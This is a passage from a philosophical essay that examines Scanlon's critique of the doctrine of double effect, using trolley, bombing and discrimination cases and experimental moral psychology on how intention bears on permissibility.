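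As written, Scanlon's rule forbids the eliminationist's raid, because it destroys no soldiers or weapons. But McMahan asks what justifies the rule. Scanlon might say that it matters whether the deaths cause the victory or merely accompany whatever causes it. McMahan doubts that this causal difference could matter so much on its own. He cites an argument by Victor Tadros about a runaway trolley that is heading for five people. In one version, a falling asteroid knocks the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the other, the asteroid knocks a large man into the trolley's path, and his body stops it. If causal relations mattered apart from anyone's intentions, the first outcome should be better than the second, but it does not seem to be.

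Scanlon's treatment of the hospital cases suggests a better reply. In those cases, the five could not demand an exception because they had no claim to benefit from the other patient's death. Under the same principle, an army could not count what it gains by killing voters, or by killing civilians so that soldiers desert. It could still count the loss of a munitions plant, because that would be just as useful if everyone nearby had escaped. The principle concerns the benefits that people may count when deciding what to do, so it does not apply to asteroids. Thomson's pilot bombs a factory and a hospital and wins, as it turns out, because of the children's deaths. Under this principle, he may still drop his bombs if the expected value of destroying the factory is enough to justify the raid.

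But this reply raises a difficulty for Scanlon in Thomson's *Loop* case, where a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The side track loops back, so the trolley would kill the five from the other direction if hitting the one person did not stop it. Scanlon agrees with Thomson that the bystander may turn the trolley, although the five are saved only because it hits someone. He recognizes that this judgment is a problem for a general ban on justifying deaths by their advantages to others, and says that any defensible ban may have to be weaker and more complex.

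McMahan does not share the intuition about Loop. He supposes that the bystander turns the trolley and then discovers that she could free the person on the side track in time. If she may use his body to stop the trolley, she may refuse to free him, and McMahan sees little moral difference between refusing and pushing a man onto the track. Scanlon could avoid the difficulty by agreeing with McMahan, but he would then lose one of his counterexamples to double effect.

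McMahan also complains that double effect already explains these cases simply and generally, so he sees no reason to exchange it for a collection of separate exceptions, some of which seem ad hoc. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that contractualism does not look for a single universal principle, and that it can deal better with complicated cases because it examines exceptions one by one. That is fair, but each exception still needs a reason. Wołk's reason why terror bombing is not a legitimate exception is that the bomber "acts with the intent to harm civilians", which is the explanation Scanlon was trying to replace.

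### Do defenders confuse the two uses?

Even if Scanlon can explain the cases without appealing to intention, that does not show that defenders of double effect have confused the deliberative and critical uses of a principle, as he claims. He thinks they correctly notice that a terror bomber reasons badly, since the bomber thinks that demoralizing the public justifies killing people, but wrongly conclude that this bad reasoning makes the raid impermissible.

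Lippert-Rasmussen tests this diagnosis with another pair of pilots. The Altruistic Terror Bomber attacks civilians to end the war and keep total civilian deaths to a minimum. She will also make money from the raid, but she considers this irrelevant. The Selfish Tactical Bomber attacks an ammunition factory only because the attack will make him money, and he does not care about the civilians who will die.

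The selfish pilot seems to reason worse than the altruist. If defenders of double effect were mistaking bad reasoning for a reason against the act, they should be more inclined to condemn his raid than hers. Instead, they condemn her raid, because she intends to kill civilians and he does not. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that they are not confusing the two uses.

Wołk instead takes Lippert-Rasmussen to be saying that the selfish pilot deliberates better, and adds that the altruist does not deliberate at all. This is hard to reconcile with the description of the altruist, who has thought about the number of deaths and put her own profit aside. Wołk also says that double effect would condemn both raids. On a strict reading of Mangan's second condition, it might, because the selfish pilot is not aiming at the good effect that is supposed to justify the deaths. But that is a different objection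 from the one defenders of double effect make to terror bombing.

Scanlon can answer that he agrees with the defenders that the altruist's raid is impermissible, and is accusing them only of explaining a correct judgment badly. People may be prone to this mistake only when the act really is wrong, in which case they would not make it about the selfish pilot. This answer is less convincing for McMahan's original pair, since both pilots hit the same facility and Scanlon has to say that people who condemn only the terror bomber are judging wrongly. His distinction does not explain why bad reasoning would mislead them about the terror bomber's raid but not about a raid on the same facility by a pilot who wants only money.

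Stuchlik (2012), in *A Critique of Scanlon on Double Effect*, also argues that Scanlon cannot account for how people ordinarily reason about such cases. But to avoid the implausible verdicts that Scanlon says double effect gives in other cases, he interprets the doctrine as a principle about when it is "licit" to inflict harm, a notion he connects with permissibility but does not equate with it.

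Wołk thinks Scanlon's criticism works only against an absolutist form of double effect, because *Moral Dimensions* describes the doctrine as the claim that aiming at an innocent person's death is always wrong. *Degrees of Double Effect* (Wedgwood 2009) defends a more moderate version, which claims only that causing something bad by carrying out an intention to cause it is worse, other things equal, than causing it while merely foreseeing it. This version can avoid some counterexamples. For instance, it could allow the vengeful doctor to give her patient the drug if his need outweighs her bad intention. But Scanlon's distinction still applies, because even this version counts her intention against giving the drug.

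### The question Scanlon left open

In 2000, Scanlon said that it would take a more general argument to show that an intention can never make an act wrong, and that it was "unclear whether such an argument could succeed". His theory suggests investigating the question by asking what reasons agents, or the people affected by their acts, would have to insist on a principle that made permissibility depend on intention. In the examples he examined, such as what patients may expect of their doctors, he found that intention was at most derivatively relevant. It was not a "basic wrong-making feature", his term for something that makes an act wrong at the most fundamental level.

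He also said he knew of no satisfactory explanation of why the difference between intended and foreseen harm should matter. Markoč, who worked with Scanlon at Harvard, similarly concludes that the best evidence for the irrelevance thesis is the failure of attempts to justify the relevance of intention. A successful attempt would therefore undermine much of the case for the thesis.

Lillehammer thinks contractualism itself might provide a reason to count intentions. For all Scanlon has shown, people could reasonably reject a principle that ignores the intentions behind otherwise permissible treatment of them. Lillehammer describes a "punitive bomber" who kills civilians simply to exterminate them, rather than to win the war or as a side effect of hitting a military target. He says that even someone who sees no moral difference between tactical and terror bombing might think this impermissible.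 Scanlon's rule forbids the raid if it brings no military advantage. But if the bombs also destroy an important munitions plant, the rule may permit it, and the people living nearby might want a stricter principle.

McMahan concedes that a contractualist might not include a principle that makes acts wrong solely because of the agent's intention. One reason is that it is hard to say what the people near the plant would gain from such a principle, since just as many of them would die if another pilot bombed the plant for purely military reasons.

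## What intention does affect: meaning, blame and special cases

A principle about the pilot's aims might not make the people who live near the munitions plant any safer, but they could still care a great deal about why he bombed them. Scanlon accounts for this concern with his notion of *meaning*. As Lillehammer reports it, the meaning of an act is the significance, for the agent and for other people, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he did.

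Suppose two people each pull a drowning child from a pond. One acts for the child's sake. The other, a rescuer Markoč describes, wants only praise. Both act permissibly, and both children survive, but the rescues differ in meaning. The parents have reason to be glad of either rescue. If they learn the second rescuer's motive, they also have reason to be disappointed in him, and perhaps to doubt that he would have helped if nobody had been watching.

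Scanlon bases his account of blame on meaning. On his view, someone is to blame if his reasons for acting reveal attitudes that impair his relations with others and so give them reason to change their own attitudes towards him. To blame him is to make that change, which need not involve punishment or even anger. For example, a woman who learns that a friend has been deceiving her may stop treating him as a friend and deal with him only when it suits them both. Scanlon thinks this can be reasonable even if the friend could not have acted otherwise, so his account is neutral on free will.

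On this account, people can deserve blame for permissible acts. Lillehammer describes a Mafioso who, for once, pays for his meal, but only because he feels like showing off. By paying the restaurant owner what he owes, he does all that morality requires. He still fails to treat the owner as an end, in one sense of that Kantian phrase, because the owner's interests and entitlements play no part in his decision. Scanlon distinguishes this sense, which concerns meaning, from another that concerns permissibility. The second sense requires only that people behave in ways others could not reasonably refuse to authorize.

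### Could double effect be about agents?

Philosophers on both sides generally accept that intentions matter to blame. A defender might therefore hope to keep double effect by applying it to agents instead of acts. Thomson suggested that Anscombe might be read as writing about fault in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, which connects the distinction between intended and foreseen consequences with "responsibility" and "credit". On that reading, the doctrine could imply that the terror bomber is more at fault than the tactical bomber, but it would imply nothing about whether either may drop his bombs.

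The difficulty Bennett raised makes even this doubtful. Both bombers ultimately aim to win a just war, and both are willing to kill the same children to do so. The only difference is that one chooses the deaths as a means, while the other accepts them as a side effect. Scanlon allows that choosing the deaths as a means may show a worse character, but says this is not evident.

Thomson gives a reason to doubt this, which she credits to Bennett. A subway train is heading for a track workman. In one version, he can save himself only by shoving another workman in front of the train to stop it. In another, he can save himself only by forcing his way into a small alcove and crushing the man who is already there. He would be using the first man as a means but not the second. Thomson thinks proceeding would be equally bad in both cases. Someone who crushes the man in the alcove behaves as if he were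 not there, and she thinks this shows just as little respect as using someone as a means.

A defender could reply that the bombers would react differently if someone evacuated the hospital. The tactical bomber would be relieved, whereas the terror bomber would have to look for other children to kill. This difference is real, but it does not always favor the tactical bomber. He may never have asked whether an evacuation was possible, while the terror bomber may have spent weeks looking for an alternative. Whether someone harms people as a means is at most one sign of character among many, so a doctrine about fault could not rely on it as double effect does in judging acts.

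Scanlon's criticism of the terror bomber's reasoning does not help here, because it depends on his view of what justifies force in war, not on a general claim that means are worse than side effects. Bennett's difficulty does not arise when the harm is itself the ultimate end. In one of Lillehammer's examples, a colleague spreads slander purely out of malice, and malice plainly reflects badly on a person.

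### When intention stands in for something else

The critics also accept that an intention sometimes affects permissibility derivatively, only because of its connection to some other reason. One way to test for this is to imagine a case with the same intention but without the other reason. If the act is then permissible, the intention itself did not make the original act wrong.

In the simplest cases, an intention helps predict what the agent will do. If someone breaks a promise in order to hurt you, his intention is evidence that he will break it at the most damaging moment and will try to hurt you again. The basic reason against his act is this risk of further harm. An agent can use such evidence about himself. A man who notices that he wants to go to a party to start a fight has a good reason to stay at home, because he will probably start one. If he goes but the host has canceled the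 party without telling him, and he spends the evening alone, his intention is just as bad but he harms nobody.

An agent's intention can also cause harm if people learn of it. In his case of a bomber who wants to kill civilians, Markoč stipulates that the bomber keeps this secret. People may suffer more, or take greater offense, if they know that a bomber was aiming at them. This extra suffering would be a reason against the raid, but it depends on what they believe about the bomber and would be just as great if they were mistaken.

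Scanlon's own examples are about trust. Someone who plans to run for office describes his strategy to a close friend, who lets him go on talking without saying that she intends to run for the same post. Scanlon thinks her silence is wrong because the man is confiding in her on the assumption that she is not a rival, and he would stop if he knew the truth. If she tells him her plans and he carries on anyway, she has the same intention but no longer wrongs him. She could also wrong him without any political ambitions of her own. If her husband were the rival and she meant to pass everything on, her silence would still let the man confide in her on a false assumption.

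Her plan to run for office need not be her reason for listening, since she may be listening only out of politeness. Scanlon says he is using "intention" in a broad, informal sense here. Thomson's irrelevance thesis concerns the intention with which someone would perform the act in question, so this example does not even appear to contradict it.

The next example is closer to the thesis. A man distraught about his personal life confides in someone he takes to be a sympathetic friend. The friend finds him ludicrous and is thinking about how to turn his troubles into a comic novel. Scanlon says the man may have something to complain about even if the novel is never written. If it was reasonable to expect his friend to listen, and the friend could easily have avoided the conversation, the friend was wrong to let it continue. The explanation is again that the man would not have confided in his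 friend if he had known what the friend was thinking. Damage to his reputation can't be the explanation, since there is no novel. If he had known that his friend was collecting material and talked anyway, he would have much less to complain about.

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon describes two ways such mistakes about someone's reasons can matter. A man may pretend to be worried about a rich relative's health because he wants to inherit her money. Or she may be generous to him only because she believes he is concerned about her, and he may take advantage of that belief. In both cases, Scanlon says, the more basic requirement is not to mislead people about one's intentions or exploit their mistakes about those intentions.

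Scanlon says in a later reply that when someone presents himself as having better reasons than he has, his bad reason makes the act blameworthy, and that this counts against doing it, though rarely decisively. Markoč objects that this is not very different from saying that intention affects permissibility directly, and he sees nothing in the reply to prevent the same reasoning from applying whenever someone acts for a bad reason. This is a good objection to the reply, but Scanlon would do better to rely on the requirement not to mislead people. That requirement explains why a man who is after his relative's money should not feign concern for her, and it does not condemn him if he visits her and cheerfully admits his motive.

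Scanlon tries the same approach on the hospital cases. Patients let hospital staff handle and even cut into their bodies because they assume the staff are trying to make them better. They accept that they may have to wait for an operating room because other patients have needs too. But they assume that nobody will aim to make them worse without their permission, even to help others. A doctor who withholds medicine to get a patient's organs violates this understanding. On this account, intention matters only because patients reasonably expect staff to have certain aims and not others.

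Scanlon then doubts whether intention matters even in this way. Patients may expect only that the staff follow the rule he used to explain Drug/Transplant, and that rule does not mention anyone's aims. Doctors who take the rule seriously will have good intentions as a result, but a doctor who violates it acts wrongly because he did not treat his patient. This second explanation seems better, since a patient whose doctor withheld the medicine out of laziness would have the same complaint.

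A promise about intention can't be restated in this way. Suppose the woman in McMahan's example has promised her brother that she will visit their father only to make peace with him, and not to ask for money. If she would be going for the money, she may not go, and no description of the visit that leaves out her purpose will explain why. Even so, the basic reason she may not go is her promise. If her brother released her from it, her purpose would no longer matter in this way. Similarly, if she had promised him never to visit on a Sunday, the day of her visit would matter, but that wouldn't show that the day of the week has moral importance of its own.

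### Threats and humiliation

In *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*, Heuer (2015) complains that supporters of the irrelevance thesis tend to overlook ways other than double effect in which intention might affect permissibility. Threats are one candidate. Scanlon discusses an employer who threatens to sack an employee unless she has sex with him. The obvious explanation of why the threat is wrong is that sacking her would be wrong, but Scanlon concedes that this fails if the employer has independent and sufficient reasons to make her redundant.

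He suggests instead that the threat unjustifiably subjects her to the employer's control, or leaves her worse off. *Threats and Offers* (2008), a blog post about a draft of Scanlon's book, explains how a threat can do this by changing the significance of her options. After the threat, refusing to have sex with the employer also means losing her job. A colleague who warned her about the employer's plans would not wrong her, because the colleague would not be the one making her job depend on sex. The employer would restrict her choice in the same way whether he wanted sex or only wanted to see her frightened, so this restriction seems to be the basic reason the threat is wrong.

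Lillehammer thinks deliberate humiliation is a harder case for Scanlon. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and were thrown out in the first round, after the judges turned away in disgust. The story is true, it will come out eventually, and you would admit it if asked, but you would strongly prefer not to have it exposed in a cruel or mocking way. I tell it just to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that my intention shows I am a bully, that I have broken a more basic rule against exploiting people's vulnerability, or that my intention makes the act worse without making it impermissible. None of these replies satisfies Lillehammer. He says that humiliating you is the act itself, and that anyone who understands what I am doing needs no deeper explanation of why it is wrong.

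But suppose another friend tells the story just as mockingly because he thinks it will get a laugh, although he can see that you are mortified. He isn't trying to humiliate you, but he still should not tell it, and the predictable injury is enough to explain why. Lillehammer replies by imagining that you have become so used to my bullying that you no longer care. There is then no injury, but you might still think that I ought not to have tried to humiliate you. A critic has to answer that your remaining complaint is about me and how I regard you, which is what Scanlon means by the meaning of an act. This answer is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who is sure that the attempt itself was impermissible.

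### Discrimination

An employer with two equally good applicants may usually choose either. If he turns one down because she is black, nearly everyone thinks he acts wrongly, although he could permissibly have rejected her for another reason. In this ordinary case, the reason for a decision seems to make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

Discrimination also makes it hard to maintain that advice about intentions is always absurd. A lawyer could sensibly tell the employer that he may reject the applicant because she lacks experience but not because of her race, and few people would find this advice strange. Markoč says that philosophers who think intentions affect permissibility may find nothing strange in telling the pilot to consider his intention either. He counts Niko Kolodny among these philosophers and cites a 2011 article of his on this point.

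In Scanlon's account, racial discrimination is insulting because it expresses the view that some people are inferior or socially unacceptable. But he thinks it is crucial that many people share this view, so those it insults lose access to important goods and opportunities. *Widespread Discrimination* (2008), another post on the same blog, describes how a draft of his book changed the writer's mind. The writer had thought that discrimination was bad because it treated people as mere examples of a type, an objection that applies equally to discrimination by eye color. This overlooked the greater harm of widespread exclusion. Someone whom one eccentric employer rejects for having green eyes can look for work elsewhere, which is much harder when most employers discriminate.

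If this is right, the employer's reason matters because it makes his decision part of a damaging pattern. Markoč also gives discriminatory intention as an example of derivative relevance. Such an intention can make an act wrong, but only because the act keeps the victim from important goods or opportunities.

Lillehammer objects that this does not explain the wrong in a single act of discrimination. There may be nothing wrong in principle with asking people to show their papers. But if I ask for yours only because I enjoy displaying my power and getting away with it, you could reasonably think that my reason is part of why I wrong you. One could reply that demanding someone's papers is an imposition that needs a justification, and my enjoyment does not provide one. Asking out of boredom would be just as wrong. If the police were looking for a fugitive who matched your description, I would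 have a justification even if I asked mainly for the pleasure of it. I would then be like the pilot who hits a legitimate target for a bad reason, and critics would say that I act permissibly but badly.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2005) applies the irrelevance thesis to discrimination, arguing that people's aims never determine whether a law, policy or decision wrongfully discriminates. She distinguishes classifying people by a trait, which is often harmless (a minimum driving age classifies people by age), from doing so wrongfully. People can classify without intending to. Some orchestras, for example, audition musicians behind a screen because even a well-meaning director may hear a player differently after seeing who is playing. Hellman would ask whether a decision violates norms of fair treatment, and consider the decision-maker's aims only when judging blame.

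The orchestra example shows that discrimination can be wrong without a bad intention, but a bad intention could still be one of several things that make a decision wrong. Hellman discusses a case that seems to support this possibility. In 1973, the United States Supreme Court struck down a rule that limited food stamps to households of related people. There was evidence that legislators had added the rule to exclude hippies. Justice William Brennan wrote that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group "cannot constitute a legitimate governmental interest". But the rule also did not serve the program's goals of feeding poor households and supporting agriculture. It therefore lacked a justification, and the wish to harm hippies could not supply one. On this reading, the legislators' intention did not undermine an otherwise justified rule.

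Hellman says that mental processes other than intentions may still matter. The distinction is important because an employer can discriminate without aiming at anything to do with race. He may want only a pleasant office or satisfied customers, and reject black applicants because he thinks they would get in the way. His aim could be innocent in itself, and the objection is to how he selects people to achieve it. So even if his reasoning makes the decision wrong, it does not follow that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it.

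The opposing view treats racist attitudes as basic. *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis* (Garcia 2018) argues against Scanlon and others that wrongful racial discrimination is discriminatory behavior tainted by someone's racist attitudes. This fits the common conviction that racism is wrong in itself, apart from its effects. But "someone" could be a person other than the agent. A clerk might apply a racist superior's rule without knowing its purpose. If the clerk's decision is wrongful because of the superior's attitudes, the clerk's own intention does not explain why.

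The law gives conflicting evidence about how much intention matters. Dinur's *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination* says that in American law a finding of intentional discrimination generally means that someone has broken the rules, although the exact role of intention is complex and controversial. In European law, a claimant need only show unjustified differential treatment on a prohibited ground, and doesn't have to prove prejudice or an intention to discriminate, according to LawEuro's *Circumstances irrelevant for the finding of discrimination*, which reproduces part of a handbook on European law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the claim that law has strongly influenced people's moral intuitions about discrimination. If it has, some of the confidence that intention is central may come from familiarity with one legal system.

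Testing whether intention is basic requires removing the exclusion and the insult to see whether anything wrong remains. Markoč removes both in his case of an employer who fires an incompetent worker for refusing to sleep with him. Markoč found it odd to make the decision to fire the worker depend on the employer's intention.

In one case from the literature on harmless discrimination, the victim even benefits. A law firm's hiring committee accepts an application from Marta. The members do not want Hispanic colleagues, so they use their contacts to get her a more generous offer from the firm she most wanted to join. They hide their motives, and she is grateful. She has lost no opportunity and heard no insult. The critics have to say that the committee may do this, and that its reasons, however contemptible, affect only what the act means and how much the members are to blame. Anyone who is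 sure that the committee acts impermissibly has a strong reason to think that a racist attitude can make an act wrong in its own right. That would refute the view that an agent's reasons matter only derivatively, but it would not establish double effect, since the committee does not harm Marta as an end, a means or a side effect.

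## How people treat intention when they judge what may be done

Several arguments in this dispute depend on how people think. The looking-inward objection is persuasive partly because nobody seems to make decisions by looking inward. Thomson's suggestion that people confuse bad acts with bad people and Scanlon's narrower version of it are both claims about psychology. Philosophers mostly support such claims with their own reactions to examples, but medical researchers and psychologists have collected reactions from other people.

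### Doctors who examine their intentions

Some doctors who care for the dying ask themselves what they intend, though Thomson thought it absurd for a hospital official to answer a question about morphine by asking a doctor much the same thing. For *Narratives of 'Terminal Sedation', and the Importance of the Intention-Foresight Distinction*, Douglas, Kerridge and Ankeny (2013) interviewed 18 Australian palliative care specialists about sedation at the end of life. The paper describes four cases in which a patient received large doses of sedatives shortly before death, which may well have hastened it. Almost all the specialists insisted that what they did was different from euthanasia. Some said that difficult cases require doctors to reflect on their intentions, and that this may involve "mental gymnastics". Nearly all thought that even then doctors should try to intend only to relieve symptoms.

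Religion does not explain their answers, since most were agnostics or atheists. Nor did they seem to have an ideological objection to euthanasia. Douglas and colleagues attribute their attitude mainly to the need to maintain a clear professional role. Other doctors may be less careful, since earlier Australian research suggested that general physicians and surgeons sometimes give these drugs with ambiguous intentions, which comes close to "slow euthanasia".

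So some people do consult their intentions, in circumstances very like those in Thomson's example. It is less clear that these doctors think a bad intention would make the sedation impermissible. Euthanasia was illegal throughout Australia at the time, so a specialist who admitted aiming at a patient's death would have been confessing to a crime. Someone whose professional role depends on the distinction also has a reason to use it when describing unclear cases.

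Even if the specialists were candid, intention might matter to them only because it affects other things, such as the dose they give. Once the patient is comfortable, a doctor who wants only to relieve pain has no reason to increase the dose, but a doctor who wants the patient dead does. Specialists might therefore check their intentions to avoid giving too much. Their concern with their role also fits Scanlon's suggestion that patients trust hospital staff to have certain aims.

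Doctors' answers to questions about their intentions may also be ambiguous. Lynn Jansen has argued that "intention" has two ordinary meanings, one of them equivalent to foresight. In *Double meanings will not save the principle of double effect* (2014), Douglas, Kerridge and Ankeny call this idea bewildering. The specialists, at least, can hardly have been using the word to mean foresight, because a doctor who expects a drug to hasten death could not intend only relief if intending included expecting.

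### Permissibility and blame in Cushman's experiments

Writers on moral psychology often use "moral judgment" to cover several different questions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), for instance, say that moral judgments can change dramatically depending on whether someone intended the good or the bad effects of an act. In their example, a person who raises a hand and hits a neighbor may seem more "morally culpable" if they did it on purpose than if they were trying to answer a question. Thomson and Scanlon would agree, because this is a judgment about blame. Researchers who want to test Thomson and Scanlon's view of where people go wrong have to ask about permissibility separately.

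*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) tested how moral judgments depend on what an agent wants, what the agent believes and what happens, using volunteers on a website. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The story states whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether it does. Cushman used all eight combinations of these facts in eight different settings, which made 64 stories. Each participant read eight stories and answered one of four questions about them: how wrong the behavior was, whether it was permissible or forbidden, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment the agent deserved. For each question, 160 participants answered on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained.

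| Question | Agent believed harm would occur | Agent wanted harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether the partner's hand got burned was a matter of luck, and it made a considerable difference to ratings of Jenny's blame but almost none to ratings of permissibility. This suggests that people who were asked about permissibility were not simply reporting how much they blamed her, since luck should then have affected both ratings equally.

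In a further experiment, the partner always got burned, but in some versions the partner had let go of Jenny's piece and was burned by picking up another piece of hot metal. People blamed a malicious Jenny less in these versions than when nobody got hurt, while their judgments of wrongness followed much the same pattern as before. Cushman found something similar with a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies from hazelnuts already in the salad. When the rival was unharmed, 19.5 percent of participants would have given the runner no prison time, compared with 34.5 percent when the rival died. In a second sample, the figures were 16 and 45 percent. The unrelated cause of death seems to have distracted some people from the attempted murder. Cushman concludes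 that people use one mental process to identify who caused a harm, which contributes mainly to blame and punishment, and another to assess the agent's state of mind, which determines judgments of wrongness and permissibility.

In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) also hold that people weigh mental states and outcomes differently depending on the kind of moral judgment they are making. They cite these experiments to show that people judging wrongness look mainly at the agent's mind.

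This is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that people say "impermissible" when they mean "blameworthy". But Thomson's suggestion was that they confuse a bad act with a bad person, and Jenny is equally nasty whether or not her partner lets go in time. Luck would also have made little difference if participants had been rating her character, or the quality of her decision, which is what people assess when they use a principle critically in Scanlon's sense. Cushman asked about behavior that was already over, which may have encouraged people to assess Jenny rather than consider what she had reason to do.

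The large effect of belief supports neither side, since anyone who expects to burn someone's hand has a reason not to weld. The effect of desire is more relevant. People judged Jenny more harshly when she expected the burn and wanted it than when she expected it but only wanted to join the metal. This is close to the difference between harm as an end and harm as a foreseen side effect. But finishing a class exercise does not justify burning anyone, so both acts are wrong. The result therefore suggests that wanting a harm makes a wrong act seem worse, but not that it can make a permissible act wrong.

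One detail of the results favors the critics. Cushman found no significant interaction between belief and desire in the permissibility ratings, which suggests that wanting the burn moved the ratings towards "forbidden" even when Jenny did not think welding would cause one. In that case, she may be malicious, but she does not intend to burn anyone by welding, so double effect gives no reason to object to what she does. If people still rated her behavior as less permissible, they were probably judging Jenny rather than her act. However, Cushman warns that participants may have inferred beliefs from desires, so they may have suspected that she did expect the burn.

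### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Thomson's explanation works best for malice, so it matters whether people also distinguish harming someone as a means from harming them as a side effect. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined the results of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They included only judgments about what someone should do, such as whether an act was wrong or which option the participant would choose, and not judgments about blame.

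Many of these studies used two trolley cases. In *Switch*, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In *Footbridge*, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Typically about 85 percent of people accept turning the trolley, and about 12 percent accept pushing the man. But the cases differ in more than one way, and Feltz and May found that physical contact accounts for much of the gap. When different groups judged the two kinds of case on a scale, their average answers differed by 0.99 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out answers are) in studies with contact and 0.41 in studies without it. When the same people judged both, the differences were 0.71 with contact and 0.24 without.

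Thomson's Loop case avoids the problem of contact, because the bystander never touches the man whose body stops the trolley. Researchers compare it with Man-in-Front, where a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect. Mikhail found that 48 percent of people accepted turning the trolley in Loop and 62 percent in Man-in-Front, and Hauser and colleagues found 56 and 72 percent. But Zimmerman later found 89 percent in both cases, and May found 77 percent in both. Feltz and May think studies like Zimmerman's and May's were probably too small to detect the difference. They found no sign that researchers had left null results unpublished, and conclude that the effect without contact is small but real.

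A small effect is still awkward for Thomson's explanation, since the bystander in Loop does not seem to be a worse person than the bystander in Man-in-Front. But the effect doesn't show that people care about intention, because the two cases differ in what stops the trolley, whatever the bystander intends. Someone who followed Bennett's rule against producing good by means of bad, which does not mention intention, would also judge Loop more harshly. McMahan's two pilots, who differ only in their aims, would be a cleaner test.

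In studies by Cushman and Young (2011), the difference between means and side effects influenced moral judgments through people's views about what the agent intended. Moral judgments can also influence views about intention. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) reports three experiments with 660 participants, in which people saw harms as more intentional when nothing justified them. Kupfer and colleagues likewise describe a "backwards inference" from outcomes to the agent's state of mind. So some people may say that the bystander in Loop meant to harm the man because they already think the bystander acted wrongly.

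### Working out what Hank intended

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) also studied how judgments of intention and permissibility are related, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. They told 100 people about Hank, who throws a switch and sends a trolley from the main track to a side track. There were 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether it was permissible for Hank to throw the switch, and whether he did it to kill the people on the side track or to avoid killing those on the main track.

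In every version, participants were more likely to think Hank was trying to save people than trying to kill them. They most suspected him of trying to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. His physical act was the same each time, so participants had to infer his aim from who lived and who died.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of this reasoning. It represents Hank's choice as a diagram of his options, their effects and the value he places on those effects. In the model, he intends an effect if removing it from the diagram would change his best choice. Without the death of the man on the side track, Hank would still throw the switch to save the five, so the death is a side effect. Without the rescue of the five, he would have no reason to throw it, so the rescue is intended. In Loop, the model implies that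 the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend to kill him, which is the problem of closeness again.

An observer cannot see what Hank values, so the model estimates the probability that he intended harm from what he did. It then predicts how permissible people will find the act:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The intention score falls as harmful intent becomes more likely, dropping below one half once the probability exceeds 30 percent. The lives score rises with the number of people saved minus the number killed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' answers. But the weight of 0.8 is not a reliable measure of how much people care about intention, because a simpler version that did not fit this weight still had a correlation of 0.95.

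A more basic difficulty is that inferred intention could predict judgments of permissibility without influencing them. If Hank saves one stranger by killing five, the extra deaths are enough to make his act wrong, and they also lead people to suspect that he wanted to kill. Participants thought it highly impermissible for Hank to save one stranger by killing two others, but permissible if the one was his brother, in which case they no longer thought he meant to kill the two. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the model explains the difference by what people infer about Hank's intention. But many people think a man may give extra weight to his brother's life, which would both justify the act in their eyes and give them an innocent explanation of why he did it.

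Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe another case, which they did not test on participants. A trolley is heading towards one person. An agent can throw a switch that sends it towards five others, and then throw a second switch that diverts it onto an empty track. The researchers expect people to accept throwing the first switch only if the agent intends to throw the second. She would have to consider her own plans before throwing the first switch, and nobody would find that odd. A critic of double effect can agree that her intention matters here, because it affects whether the five will die.

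### Common judgments as moral evidence

Experiments can directly test a claim that people are confused, but they bear less directly on double effect itself. Everyone might share the same mistake, so even a unanimous survey would not show that intention affects permissibility. A defender such as Moschella, who argues from what an absolute prohibition can reasonably demand, does not need most people to agree. But many defenders argue that the doctrine explains firm common judgments, and Feltz and May point out that this argument is weaker if ordinary moral thinking does not give the doctrine's distinction much weight.

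How well the strong reaction to Footbridge supports the doctrine of double effect depends on why physical contact matters. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks that contact and harming as a means combine to set off a mental alarm that responds to typical acts of violence. If so, the reaction is poor evidence for the doctrine, which does not mention physical contact. Feltz and May also consider the possibility that contact only helps people notice that someone is being used as a means, just as having one's eyes open helps one see that an object is red. In that case, the reaction would still support the doctrine. Or perhaps about half of people draw a sharp distinction and the rest draw none, which would produce similar averages. Their data are compatible with all these explanations.

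Their figures also combine answers about what participants would do with answers about whether an act is wrong, so they do not show whether people apply the distinction to their own choices as much as to other people's. That is what one would most like to know about Scanlon's deliberative use of principles.

Euthanasia is one of the main applications of the doctrine of double effect, but evidence from the general public supports the doctrine less here. In a series of experiments by Feltz, people judged some kinds of euthanasia the same way whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect. They cared most about whether the patient had asked to die. The palliative care specialists insisted on the distinction between means and side effect, but the participants' answers are closer to Thomson's view that the doctor should consider the patient's condition and wishes.

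## Whether acting for a better reason is among the agent's options

Thomson believes that what a patient needs can settle what someone may give her, even if the giver wishes her dead. In her clearest example, Alfred means to poison his dying wife, but the supposed poison is the only cure for her illness. Thomson asks whether he may give it to her and answers, "Surely yes."

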